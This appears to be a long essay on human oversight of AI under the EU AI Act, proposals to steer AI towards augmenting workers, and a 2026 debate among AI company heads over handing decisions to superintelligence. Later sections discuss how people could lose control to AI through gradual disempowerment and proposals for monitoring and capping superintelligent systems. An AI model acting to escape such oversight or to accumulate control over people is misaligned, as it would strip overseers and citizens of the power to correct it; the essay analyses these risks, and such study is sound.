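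An overseer sometimes needs to say that she doesn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated this answer. When money was at stake, people asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers, but they were still less willing to say "I don't know" than people without AI. An employer could make this answer easier to give by adding a third button that lets the recruiter send an application to a colleague.

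### The moral crumple zone

An overseer who cannot do the job may also take the blame for decisions that carry her name. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times, she calls the operator a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails.

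One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing, without reliable speed readings. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The stall warning probably added to the confusion. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings, and it could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response.

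Elish pointed out that accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. The automation had left them out of practice and then returned control at a critical moment, much as Bainbridge had predicted. The idea of a crumple zone gives a reason to ask, before an accident, whether the person who will be held responsible for a system can control it. It does not determine how much blame each party deserves, and the pilots did make mistakes.

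The AI Act gives the recruiter some protection, because its duties fall on the provider and the deployer. A regulator that found unfair rejections would pursue the supermarket chain or its supplier, not her. But she could still lose her job because of the log of her approvals. The chain could point to her training and her override button as proof that it had done its part.

### Approving a decision and correcting one

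The phrase "human in the loop" covers very different arrangements. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and "on the loop" if it produces decisions by default but she can prevent or change them. It compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A recruiter is a gate if the software cannot invite any candidates until she approves the list, and a switch if the invitations go out at six o'clock unless she intervenes.

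Baum and Laux argue that a recruiter who must approve every list of applicants, but does so without reading it, might satisfy the wording of the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing". She would not provide oversight, which they define as being systematically prepared and able to monitor the process and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A well-prepared person who intervenes only when needed can therefore protect applicants better than one who approves everything unread.

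The distinction is useful but fits Article 14 imperfectly. Baum and Laux hold that an overseer, as such, is never a necessary part of the decision. The two-person rule for biometric identification makes the overseer a necessary part, because nobody may act on a match until two people confirm it. Baum and Laux would answer that one person can have both roles, but they warn that this is risky because someone who helps run a process loses some of the distance needed to judge it.

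Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor. A robot has a real loop, in which information comes in from sensors and instructions go back to motors, but a hiring decision does not return to where it started. In everyday speech, being "kept in the loop" means receiving information without having to act on it, which is a poor description of control. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system look safe by mentioning a person without showing what she does. To test for it, they ask what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence supports that. The European Commission's guidance on employment describes an example of the problem at a ride-hailing company, where people formally oversee drivers' pay, but the algorithm sets it and appeals rarely change it.

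### What could replace a lone overseer

Legal scholars who defend oversight mostly accept that a single person at a screen is a weak safeguard. Baum and Laux recommend several layers of oversight. In hiring, the recruiter watches individual decisions, someone else looks for patterns across thousands of them, and a third person checks that the company follows the law. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied and the software shortlisted 60 men and 40 women, the recruiter could find a plausible reason for every low score. Only someone who looked at the totals would see the gap. That person would want figures from several rounds of hiring, since a gap of that size can occasionally arise by chance. For systems that act too fast for anyone to watch, Baum and Laux suggest that people set limits in advance and revise them after seeing how the system behaves.

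Another defence is that a person can do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles, which include giving reasons for a decision, slowing the process down and protecting the dignity of those it affects. An applicant may reasonably want a person to read her application, even if the result would be the same. This is a good argument for involving people, but it only partly answers Green. The stated purpose of Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the overseer also has to be good at reducing them.

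Green proposes a shift from human oversight to what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, but it could also delay useful systems, and most citizens would tire of voting on every minor algorithm. For a supermarket chain, a public vote makes little sense, but requiring evidence that oversight works still does. The chain could hide 40 good applications among the rejected ones and count how many its recruiters recover, just as an employer can plant errors in an agent's code to test the people reviewing it.

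Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. On a strict reading, if trials of hiring software showed that recruiters recovered almost none of the good applications it had rejected, the provider would have to redesign the software or keep it off the market. Whether regulators will read "effectively" that strictly depends largely on the technical standards, which were still overdue when the EU postponed the rule.

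## The proposal to steer AI towards augmentation

Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI to let people oversee it, but lets those developers decide what it is for. Several economists want to influence that decision. They argue that AI can develop in different directions, and that companies put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into making them more capable. If they are right, governments and customers could increase augmentation by changing which products are profitable.

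The proposal also gives a different reason to expect people to stay in charge, which is that workers can bargain, object or refuse if their employers still need them. These economists are more concerned with that need than with whether a person improves the machine's results, which was the main issue in medicine and chess.

### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its written answers could pass for a person's. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that putting too much effort into making machines imitate people could leave most people without power.

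His argument begins with wages. If a machine can do everything a worker does, her employer has little reason to pay her more than the machine costs. But if the machine lets her do something that neither could do alone, the employer still needs her, and she can ask for a share of what they produce. For example, an employer will pay more for someone who can drive a bulldozer than for someone who digs with a shovel.

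Knowledge gives workers a say in decisions as well as an income. Much of the knowledge a business relies on is in its employees' heads. Once the business has put that knowledge into software, it can own, copy and sell it, and can more easily ignore the employees.

Brynjolfsson then extends the argument to politics. A fully automated economy could be rich enough to support everyone, but people who were not needed for production would depend on those who controlled the technology, and could not threaten to strike if that support stopped. He calls this a trap because people who have lost their power also lack the means to recover it.

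He thinks researchers, managers and policymakers favour imitation too much. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to automate one task than to redesign the business, and labour is usually their largest cost. US policymakers tax labour more heavily than equipment.

Brynjolfsson illustrates the tax problem with two companies that each make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand workers and one with none. Both pay corporate tax, but the government also collects payroll and income taxes on the first company's wages. This example shows the difference in government revenue, but the effect on an employer's choice is clearer for a single job. Suppose an American company pays a bookkeeper $100,000 a year, and software that does her work equally well costs $105,000. The employer's payroll tax of 7.65% raises her cost to $107,650,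 so the company buys the software even though it costs more than her salary.

Brynjolfsson also believes that imitating people creates less value than augmenting them. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, people would have had plenty of clay pots and bloodletting but no modern medicine.

The argument is weakest where it links imitation to replacement. Brynjolfsson uses a chess program's alien style of play to illustrate what machines can achieve without copying people. But such engines also left people with almost nothing to add to the choice of moves. A machine can replace people without resembling them, and its developer may not be able to predict whether it will do so. Brynjolfsson concedes that the distinction between complements and substitutes can be "trickier in practice", so he prefers broad tax and training incentives to rules about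 particular technologies.

### Making expertise more valuable

In a related proposal, *What should we want from machines?* (2023), the economist Daron Acemoglu wanted developers to pursue "machine usefulness" instead of machine intelligence, and to build AI that gives people well-chosen information and leaves the decision to them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, define a technology as pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

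Expertise is valuable in the labour market only if it is needed and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in the United States controllers typically earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn the crossing guard's job in three days, while a controller needs years of training.

| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
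|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall |
| Improves existing machines | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall |
| Automates tasks | Robot that installs cables | Falls |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Device that reads blood oxygen without a blood sample | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre optic networks | Rises |

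Acemoglu and colleagues regard only the creation of new tasks as unambiguously good for workers. This standard is stricter than the usual idea of augmentation. An electric cable stripper augments an electrician, but if every electrician has one, competition may lower the price of their work. If an electrician installs 25% more cable but the price falls by 30%, they earn 12.5% less.

They illustrate the differences with three imaginary AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One tells an untrained person what to do at every step, so trained mechanics lose their advantage. Another suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic and lets her practise on realistic cases. She can then handle rarer faults, but beginners can also take on work that only experienced mechanics used to do. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a new field with almost nobody to displace. The same AI model could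 probably power all three.

In China, for example, food delivery couriers with hearing impairments received worse reviews, partly because they had to phone customers to get into buildings. In 2024 a delivery platform added a chatbot that converted text to speech and speech to text. These couriers then outperformed their hearing colleagues because they tended to have more experience. The software automated one small task, which made their other skills more valuable.

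Acemoglu and colleagues suggest several reasons why companies may not pursue such tools without government help, even when the tools are profitable. Managers may automate to weaken a union, or to avoid sharing profits with workers who are hard to replace, even if total output falls. The large AI companies have built their businesses around automation, and start-ups make what those companies will buy. Many researchers also see building machines that exceed all human abilities as their field's highest goal.

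Acemoglu and colleagues admit that nobody has authoritative estimates of how much AI development goes in each direction. In the abstract of the Brookings edition, they write that market failures lead to systematic underinvestment in pro-worker AI. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they write only that these failures "may lead to" underinvestment, which fits the evidence better.

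Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies. The most practical is probably to use the government's buying power in health care and education. Public insurance paid 43% of America's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, so officials could, for example, set payment rates for care that nurse practitioners provide with AI. They would also tax labour and equipment more equally, enforce antitrust law, direct research grants towards collaboration, and give workers more control over records of their expertise.

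The economist Joshua Gans, who co-wrote the study of London taxi drivers described earlier, argues in *wtf is pro worker ai* that the definition's aims conflict, because giving more people a capability makes it less scarce, and scarcity is part of what makes expertise valuable. Universal schooling reduced the advantage of being able to read, but nobody calls it bad for workers. Gans wants economists to identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, before they promote particular technologies. He sees no clear link between the nine policies and any such failure.

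The comparison with schooling is a good reason not to judge AI by its effect on scarce expertise alone. Gans is only partly right about the policies. Taxing labour and equipment equally would correct a specific distortion, but building AI expertise in government would make sense whether or not the market favoured automation.

Acemoglu and colleagues also rely on the claim that AI is too unreliable to do most expert work alone. They argue that an automated surgeon has to be nearly perfect, while a stethoscope can help a doctor without being perfect. But an AI that proposes diagnoses, unlike a stethoscope, can lead a doctor to give up the right one, as happened in the medical trials. The claim that AI is too unreliable was also open to doubt by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. Microsoft's diagnostic system had outscored doctors on difficult cases in 2025, though the doctors weren't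 allowed to look anything up, and Utah had been letting AI renew prescriptions since January 2026.

### Agents that people can work with

In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Stanford economist Gabriel Unger and Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan turn the economic argument into a programme for computer scientists. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but deny that AI inherently leads to it. They think designing AI for collaboration raises technical problems that researchers who aim at automation tend to overlook.

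The programme begins with "white box" agents. Developers usually judge an agent by its final output, and its intermediate steps may be hidden or too unlike human work to follow. A white box agent would show its sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties in a form that people can work with. Suppose a solicitor asks an agent to draft a shop lease. A black box agent returns only the twenty-page draft, while a white box agent also shows that it assumed the tenant would pay for roof repairs, and which clauses depend on this. The solicitor can then change the assumption, and the agent revises those clauses.

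To build such agents, developers need records of how people work, which Unger and Narayanan call process traces. A thousand finished Renaissance paintings don't include the sketches and revisions behind them, so a model trained on them cannot guide a person through making a new one. Public code repositories preserve each change to a program, but law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable records.

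Unger and Narayanan explain why this matters by imagining that open-source software had never existed, and that developers had trained coding agents to produce only finished programs in binary form, the instructions that a processor runs. A person could use such a program but could not practically read or edit it. Unger and Narayanan think software engineers would find these agents dystopian, because the agents would replace them instead of amplifying their abilities. They also think most other professions are now heading towards that world.

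The thought experiment shows why people need something they can inspect and change between the request and the result, but it does not show that they will inspect it. Coding agents already produce readable code, and programmers still approve much of it without reading it closely. A solicitor who has stopped drafting leases may also lose the skill to see why the assumption about the roof matters, which is the kind of decline Mitchell and colleagues fear. Readable steps would still let a colleague, a court or another AI check the work later, which is much harder with a binary.

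Unger and Narayanan also want agents that respond fast enough for real-time work. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes to think about every question, working with them would be more like delegation than conversation. The median blog post written with Claude in chat took 13 rounds, and a 20-minute wait in each round would add up to more than four hours. Most people would give one long instruction instead. Licklider made the same complaint about computers in 1960. But speed helps only if the agent produces its work in pieces small enough for the person to judge.

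Unger and Narayanan want the change to come from the market, starting with companies that choose collaborative systems. They report that a small but growing number of businesses have come to prefer these systems after disappointing attempts at automation. Companies that lose money by automating too much have a good reason to change. But the plan is less promising where managers profit from making workers replaceable, and a company may return to automation when a better model becomes available.

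Acemoglu expects less from voluntary change. In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, published in Social Europe, he welcomes Pope Leo XIV's warning that AI threatens human dignity, but criticises him for not challenging the industry's aim of mimicking people. Acemoglu wants antitrust enforcement and public investment as well as moral appeals.

### What users do and what workers want

Anthropic's Economic Index gives some evidence on whether people use AI for automation or augmentation. It counts a conversation as automated if it is one of the one-request sessions described earlier, or if the user mainly passes results such as error messages back to Claude. It counts a conversation as augmented if the user develops the work with Claude, asks for explanations, or has Claude check their own work.

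The augmented share of use on Claude.ai was 57% in the first report, published in February 2025, then 47% that August, 52% in November and 53% in February 2026. The automated share rose from 43% to 49%, then fell to 45% in November. Neither share moved steadily in one direction. Automation was much more common when businesses built Claude into their own software, and Anthropic classed 77% of that use as automated in 2025.

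The index measures how people work with Claude, not what happens to their jobs or anyone else's. If a shop owner drafts her own lease in a dozen exchanges, Anthropic would probably count the conversation as augmented, even though a solicitor has lost the work. A solicitor who has Claude format her footnotes may gain more time for legal judgement, but that conversation counts as automated. A rising share of augmented conversations would therefore not prove that AI was making workers' expertise more valuable.

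In 2025 Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford, including Brynjolfsson, published a survey of what workers want. They asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. For each task, workers chose a level on a five-point scale of human involvement. At level 1 the AI does the task alone, at level 3 the person and the AI are equal partners, and at level 5 the task depends on the person throughout. Level 3 was the most common choice in 47 of the occupations.

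Workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary on 47.5% of the tasks. But they also favoured automating 46.1% of them, most often to free up time for more valuable work. So a policy that promoted augmentation everywhere would ignore many workers' wishes. Workers seem to want to choose which tasks to give up. The experts' ratings date from early 2025, and the gap between how much involvement workers want and how much is necessary has probably grown since.

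### When people slow a company down

Even if workers and customers prefer augmentation, competition may stop companies from offering it. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay by a writer who works at OpenAI, imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and manufactures goods better than rivals whose staff use AI. If people only slow the company down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". If this happened across the world economy, people could lose their influence over it. That possibility is central to the 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI.

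The conclusion holds only if people add nothing except delay. It also matters who pays for mistakes. Suppose a translation agency pays a reviewer $40 per document, and in one of every 50 documents she prevents a mistake that would cost $5,000, so she is worth $100 per document. If the agency bears the full cost of mistakes, it keeps her. If its contracts limit its liability to $500, she saves it only $10 per document, so it drops her and customers bear most of the loss. Making the agency fully liable would keep her in the job without a subsidy. But if the AI improves until it makes that mistake only once in 500 documents, she is worth only $10 per document even to society, and no liability rule would justify her wages.

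Persuasion's *AI Will Create Work, Not Decimate It* replies that entrepreneurs look for new ways to combine people and machines as well as for cheaper substitutes, and that most material progress has come from such combinations. James Watt's steam engine replaced the crews who tended older, less efficient engines, but that was only the first of its effects. This is a fair correction to forecasts that count only the jobs machines take. However, earlier machines could not learn most of the new jobs they created, and AI may be able to.

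Narayanan gave a related answer in a July conference talk, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He argued that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically and hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI together. His argument is mainly about the speed of change. Slow change gives people time to learn new work and governments time to act, but competition could still remove the human step from one industry after another.

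### Who gets the augmentation

Acemoglu and colleagues accept that nearly every technology they discuss can augment one worker at the expense of another. They calculate that the earnings of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the average income from work in 2000 to 55% in 2018, while ride-hailing let many more people do the job. They also support letting nurse practitioners do more of what doctors do. The American Medical Association favors augmented intelligence but, they note, has resisted this change for decades.

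The gain and the loss can also occur in the same workplace. In *Human augmentation, not replacement*, Dégallier-Rochat, Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues (2022) argue that a technology empowers a worker if she chooses what to do, and mechanises her if the machine chooses. Software that manages staff can do both. In a warehouse, it might give the manager more control by offering three ways to organise the shift, but leave the pickers with less by telling each of them which shelf to go to next.

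Acemoglu and colleagues similarly contrast two apps. One helps cleaners with disabilities by giving them instructions and checking the finished work. The other, Amazon Flex, hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same and say the difference is the employer's intention. If so, regulating the software will not be enough, because an employer can change how it uses an app after buying it. Acemoglu and colleagues cannot predict which approach will be more profitable.

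Giving workers a say in design would help, but Elmqvist and colleagues cite research showing that most efforts to involve people in AI projects begin after developers have made the main technical decisions. Many projects inform or consult people but give them no control. Better examples include translation systems for more than 30 African languages, which contributors without formal training helped to build.

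### The automation–augmentation paradox

Raisch and Krakowski argue that a company cannot simply choose augmentation and avoid automation, because each leads to the other. When experts work with a machine, they correct it and explain their choices, and the company can use what it learns from them to automate the task. This happened with the personnel managers at JP Morgan Chase. Raisch and Krakowski call this tension a paradox, and expect companies that pursue only augmentation or only automation to harm themselves and society.

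The paradox is a particular problem for white box agents. Such an agent needs records of how solicitors work in order to show a solicitor its steps in a form she can use, and a developer can use the same records to train an agent that works without her. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting such records, often to automate work, and mention Mercor, which specialises in this, and Meta, which studies its own employees. Unger and Narayanan's research could therefore speed up the automation they want to avoid.

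Raisch and Krakowski recommend that companies manage automation and augmentation together, using the time saved by one to develop the other, as Symrise did with its perfumers. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about whole economies. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

Whether this is enough depends on how quickly people create new tasks and machines take over old ones. Suppose an economy creates 100 new kinds of expert task a year, and machines take over 5% of the existing ones each year. The number of human tasks then settles at 2,000, where gains and losses balance. If machines took over 20% a year, the number would settle at 500, and keeping 2,000 would require 400 new kinds a year. AI may help people invent new tasks faster, but it may also learn those tasks sooner.

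New tasks may also go to people other than the workers automation displaced. Acemoglu and colleagues report that automation after 1980 mainly displaced American production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required far more education. A displaced typist gains little from the growth of data science unless someone pays for her training and she can finish it.

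Acemoglu and colleagues want the law to give workers more ownership of their capabilities and creative output, since few employees would willingly train an AI system designed to replace them. Such a right could let an electrician refuse to have her repairs recorded, or charge for it. But if a developer needs recordings from only a few hundred electricians, her refusal changes little when others sell theirs. Electricians would probably have to bargain together, through a union or professional body, to get a good price or limit what the developer could build.

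## The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

The economists who want to steer AI towards augmentation fear that workers will lose bargaining power. In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued publicly about a wider version of this problem, whether people in general should let superintelligence make important decisions for them. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in nearly every kind of thinking. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division all rejected a handover, but they disagreed about who was sincere and which decisions the rejection covered.

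### The quarrel in November

At the start of the month Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that people should not "cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this should ultimately limit progress in AI. According to The Tribune, he also rejected a future in which people do whatever tasks AI systems consider worth rewarding. Altman named nobody, but in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described an economy, as only one possibility, in which AI systems share out resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. In September, Altman had endorsed Amodei's call to slow the development of AI.

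Altman also said that month that a cure for cancer would be a terrible sales pitch if it meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. However, Nash quotes him in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* as finding it "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

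Three days later the news site Axios turned these hints into an open dispute. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. She wrote that a consensus had formed among some employees that people will hand over authority, and in many cases should, if it can be done safely. She does not name her sources for these claims, and "some employees" could mean a few people or most of the company.

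The evidence on record consists of Amodei's own remarks, none of which is about who should govern a country. In February he told *The New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn the decision over to AI. He told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give people orders. He has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

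Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide containing the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* gives the wording more fully and attributes it to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Kaplan was asking about the company's vision for a better world in 5, 10 or 15 years, and the phrase appeared in brackets. A question in a slide deck is weak evidence of a plan, though it is fair to ask whether Kaplan still likes the idea.

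Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reproduces. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and compared rule by AI to autocracy. Even if autocrats made better or faster decisions, which he doubts, he thinks nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination to get them. This reason still applies once machines decide better than people. Licklider gave no reason of this kind when he described people's leadership as temporary.

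Amodei then separated governing people from automating tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He expects automation to save many lives, but would consider limits where AI builds the next generation of AI without meaningful supervision, or where jobs disappear faster than people can adapt. He also thinks people will sometimes prefer to do something themselves, even if they do it badly.

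Finally, he accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. He is largely right about the products, since every large AI company now sells agents that do more of a job alone with each release. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, also found that the executives differed less in what they did than in what they said. All of them had commercial reasons to sound reassuring, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before. Axios stood by its report.

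### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI answered the charge of sloganeering on 30 November with a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) names Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, as its authors. The proposal calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if developers align it perfectly, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the system.

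OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. The measure is convenient because every developer can calculate it, but it has no obvious human level. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were already worse than quite small language models at predicting the next word, so perplexity alone doesn't measure how far a system exceeds people.

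Limiting what AI can do also doesn't limit which decisions people hand to it. A government could let a mediocre model decide who gets a pension, while a laboratory could keep the final say over a highly capable one. Still, the proposal has substance. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work, despite a real competitive disadvantage, and that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it.

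Critics outside the companies were unimpressed by both sides. Obsolete argues that a democratic process for AI would start with whether to build it at all, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone. It quotes him telling CBS that joint oversight by elected governments might be the right direction but would be "the work of years". He has also written that the most powerful kind of AI could arrive as soon as 2027, so if he is right about both, the oversight will come after the most important decisions.

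In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's denial fits his public record, but objects that the companies reject a handover without having a workable alternative. One of the better attempts he discusses is by Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, who wants people to use trustworthy AI systems to watch the others and keep any untrustworthy ones too weak to be dangerous. Even this would need a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz concludes that the only plan that avoids both a handover and something worse is not to build superintelligence.

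### How people could lose control without a handover

The Axios article was about what people at one company believe, but people might lose control of their society even if nobody wanted them to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how this could happen through a long series of ordinary decisions, without any AI system seizing power.

The argument starts with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People can vote, take officials to court and spend their money elsewhere. These institutions also depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a song or a religion survives only if somebody passes it on. An institution that treats people badly enough loses something it needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence accounts for much of what we usually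 credit to laws and elections.

AI then removes the dependence one role at a time. Each replacement makes sense to whoever chooses it, and none of these choices is a decision to reduce human influence. A company that keeps slow human negotiators loses contracts to a rival that uses AI. A government cannot easily refuse AI in its defence planning when its neighbours use it. A lonely man who finds an AI companion more patient than his colleagues is doing nothing wrong.

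The argument is about more than jobs because the three areas are connected. A society usually repairs a failure in one by drawing on another. When factory owners became too powerful, for example, voters could get parliament to regulate them. But if people lose their place in the economy, the companies that replaced them can pay for better lobbying. The government may already depend on those companies for revenue and for the systems it runs on. AI would also increasingly produce the articles, films and conversations through which people might come to object. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become permanent and, in the worst case, leave people unable to secure even food and shelter.

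Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, describes the economic part of this process in *The Silent Consensus*, his essay on companies whose managers and owners give up control. He is less certain that the process ends badly. If the machines valued people for their own sake, people might live very well on what the machines produced, though they would have no way to insist on it.

### A state that no longer needs its workers

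The state is the clearest case. Dean Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* takes its title from James Madison, who doubted that written limits would be enough to restrain power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials willing to obey, and taxpayers willing to pay. Ball points out that automated weapons, automated offices and taxes on data centres could remove all of these needs.

Suppose a country raises 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages and workers' spending, and its government decides to halve unemployment benefit. The unions call a strike, and half the workforce stays at home for a month. If those workers also stop paying taxes for that month, the government loses about 3% of its revenue for the year. The trains and ports also stop, so ministers will probably compromise.

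Twenty years later, automated companies and their data centres provide 85% of the government's revenue and workers provide 15%. The same strike now costs the government about 0.6% of its revenue, and the trains keep running. The unions still have the same legal right to strike, but ministers have less reason to care whether they use it.

This government still has to bargain, because it now depends on whoever pays the 85%. If five companies pay equal shares, any one of them can threaten to take 17% of the revenue abroad, which is far more than the strike cost. So the people who own or control those companies may gain much of the influence that workers lose. For some time at least, gradual disempowerment could look more like rule by a few people who control many machines than rule by the machines themselves.

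Oil states offer a partial test, since their governments also need little tax revenue from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, after following countries over many decades and finding no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

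That is encouraging for democracies that adopt AI with their institutions intact. But Norway shows only that a democracy can survive when part of its revenue stops depending on workers. The Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and fight. No state has yet been able to fill all these roles without people, so we cannot learn much from history about what would happen if one could.

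### Does Amodei's distinction hold?

Amodei's distinction between governing and automating is clear enough at any one moment. An AI system that designs a cancer drug does not govern anyone, and a parliament could order it to stop. Over several years the distinction is harder to maintain, because governing also consists of tasks that AI could automate.

A ministry that runs unemployment benefit might first let AI check claims, which clears a backlog. The AI already has the data, so it then forecasts what a rule change would cost. Later it drafts the options that officials put to the minister, and the answers to questions about them from members of parliament. Each step automates a task and is easy to defend, and no one ever votes to turn over governance. After ten years the minister still signs the regulations, but she chooses among options that AI wrote, based on forecasts that nobody in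 her office can check.

Amodei could answer that the minister can refuse to sign and that voters can remove her. This is a real difference from rule by AI. It would matter a great deal in a scandal but less in an ordinary week, when nobody can see a reason to refuse. His comparison with autocracy does not help the ministry's staff either, because they see a choice between a six-week backlog and no backlog, never one between efficiency and self-determination.

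His own reasons for limiting automation are safety, jobs, trust in AI research and people's wish to do things themselves. He doesn't include the loss of bargaining power. He also expects companies and consumers to settle some of these questions separately, which is how Kulveit and colleagues think that loss would happen.

The distinction would be more useful if it separated tasks by what people lose once nobody needs them to do the work. Hardly anyone loses power over the government if AI designs cancer drugs, but if AI replaces the police, the government no longer needs officers willing to enforce an unpopular law. Lorry driving is in between, because driverless lorries may prevent many deaths but would end drivers' strikes. By this standard, a country could automate a great deal and still keep people in a few jobs that machines do better. Amodei might accept that for police and soldiers,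 since he has written at length about the danger of AI-supported tyranny.

### Could people keep power without work?

One reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that votes and laws can protect people who have no labour to withhold. The best evidence is retired people, who do little paid work and cannot strike. Governments in rich democracies are still wary of cutting their pensions, because pensioners vote. The same laws protect children and people too ill to work. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and soldiers and police still come from those workers' families. Nobody has yet seen a democracy in which almost everyone does little paid work and cannot strike.

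Ownership could replace wages as a source of both income and influence. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can eventually do all the work that growth depends on. Wages need not collapse, but they end up tied to the cost of the computing power that could replace a worker. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers. People with shares or a stake in a public fund would benefit, but those who own nothing would depend on wages or on the goodwill of voters who do.

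Spreading ownership early would therefore help, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine recommend something like it in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which compares AI to oil. But a share is a legal claim, worth what courts and governments will enforce, so ownership can't fully replace the political influence that protects it. A country would do better to distribute shares while its people still have bargaining power than to promise to do it afterwards.

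Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised another objection when the paper appeared. He doubted that people would lose power in this way if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. Someone with a loyal and very capable assistant could ask it how a bill would affect her, whether her pension fund was voting against her interests, and what she and others could do about it. Amodei makes a related suggestion in *Machines of Loving Grace*, that AI should help citizens find common ground and settle conflicts.

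I would expect this to help most where people lose influence because they don't notice what is happening.

It would help less where they notice but would lose out by acting alone. A company whose AI warns it that automation is weakening its country's workers will still lose customers if it stops automating and its rivals don't. Loyal AI also strengthens whoever has the most of it, and a ministry or a large company will have far more than a private citizen. Greenblatt worries more about a few people using AI to take power than about everyone slowly losing it.

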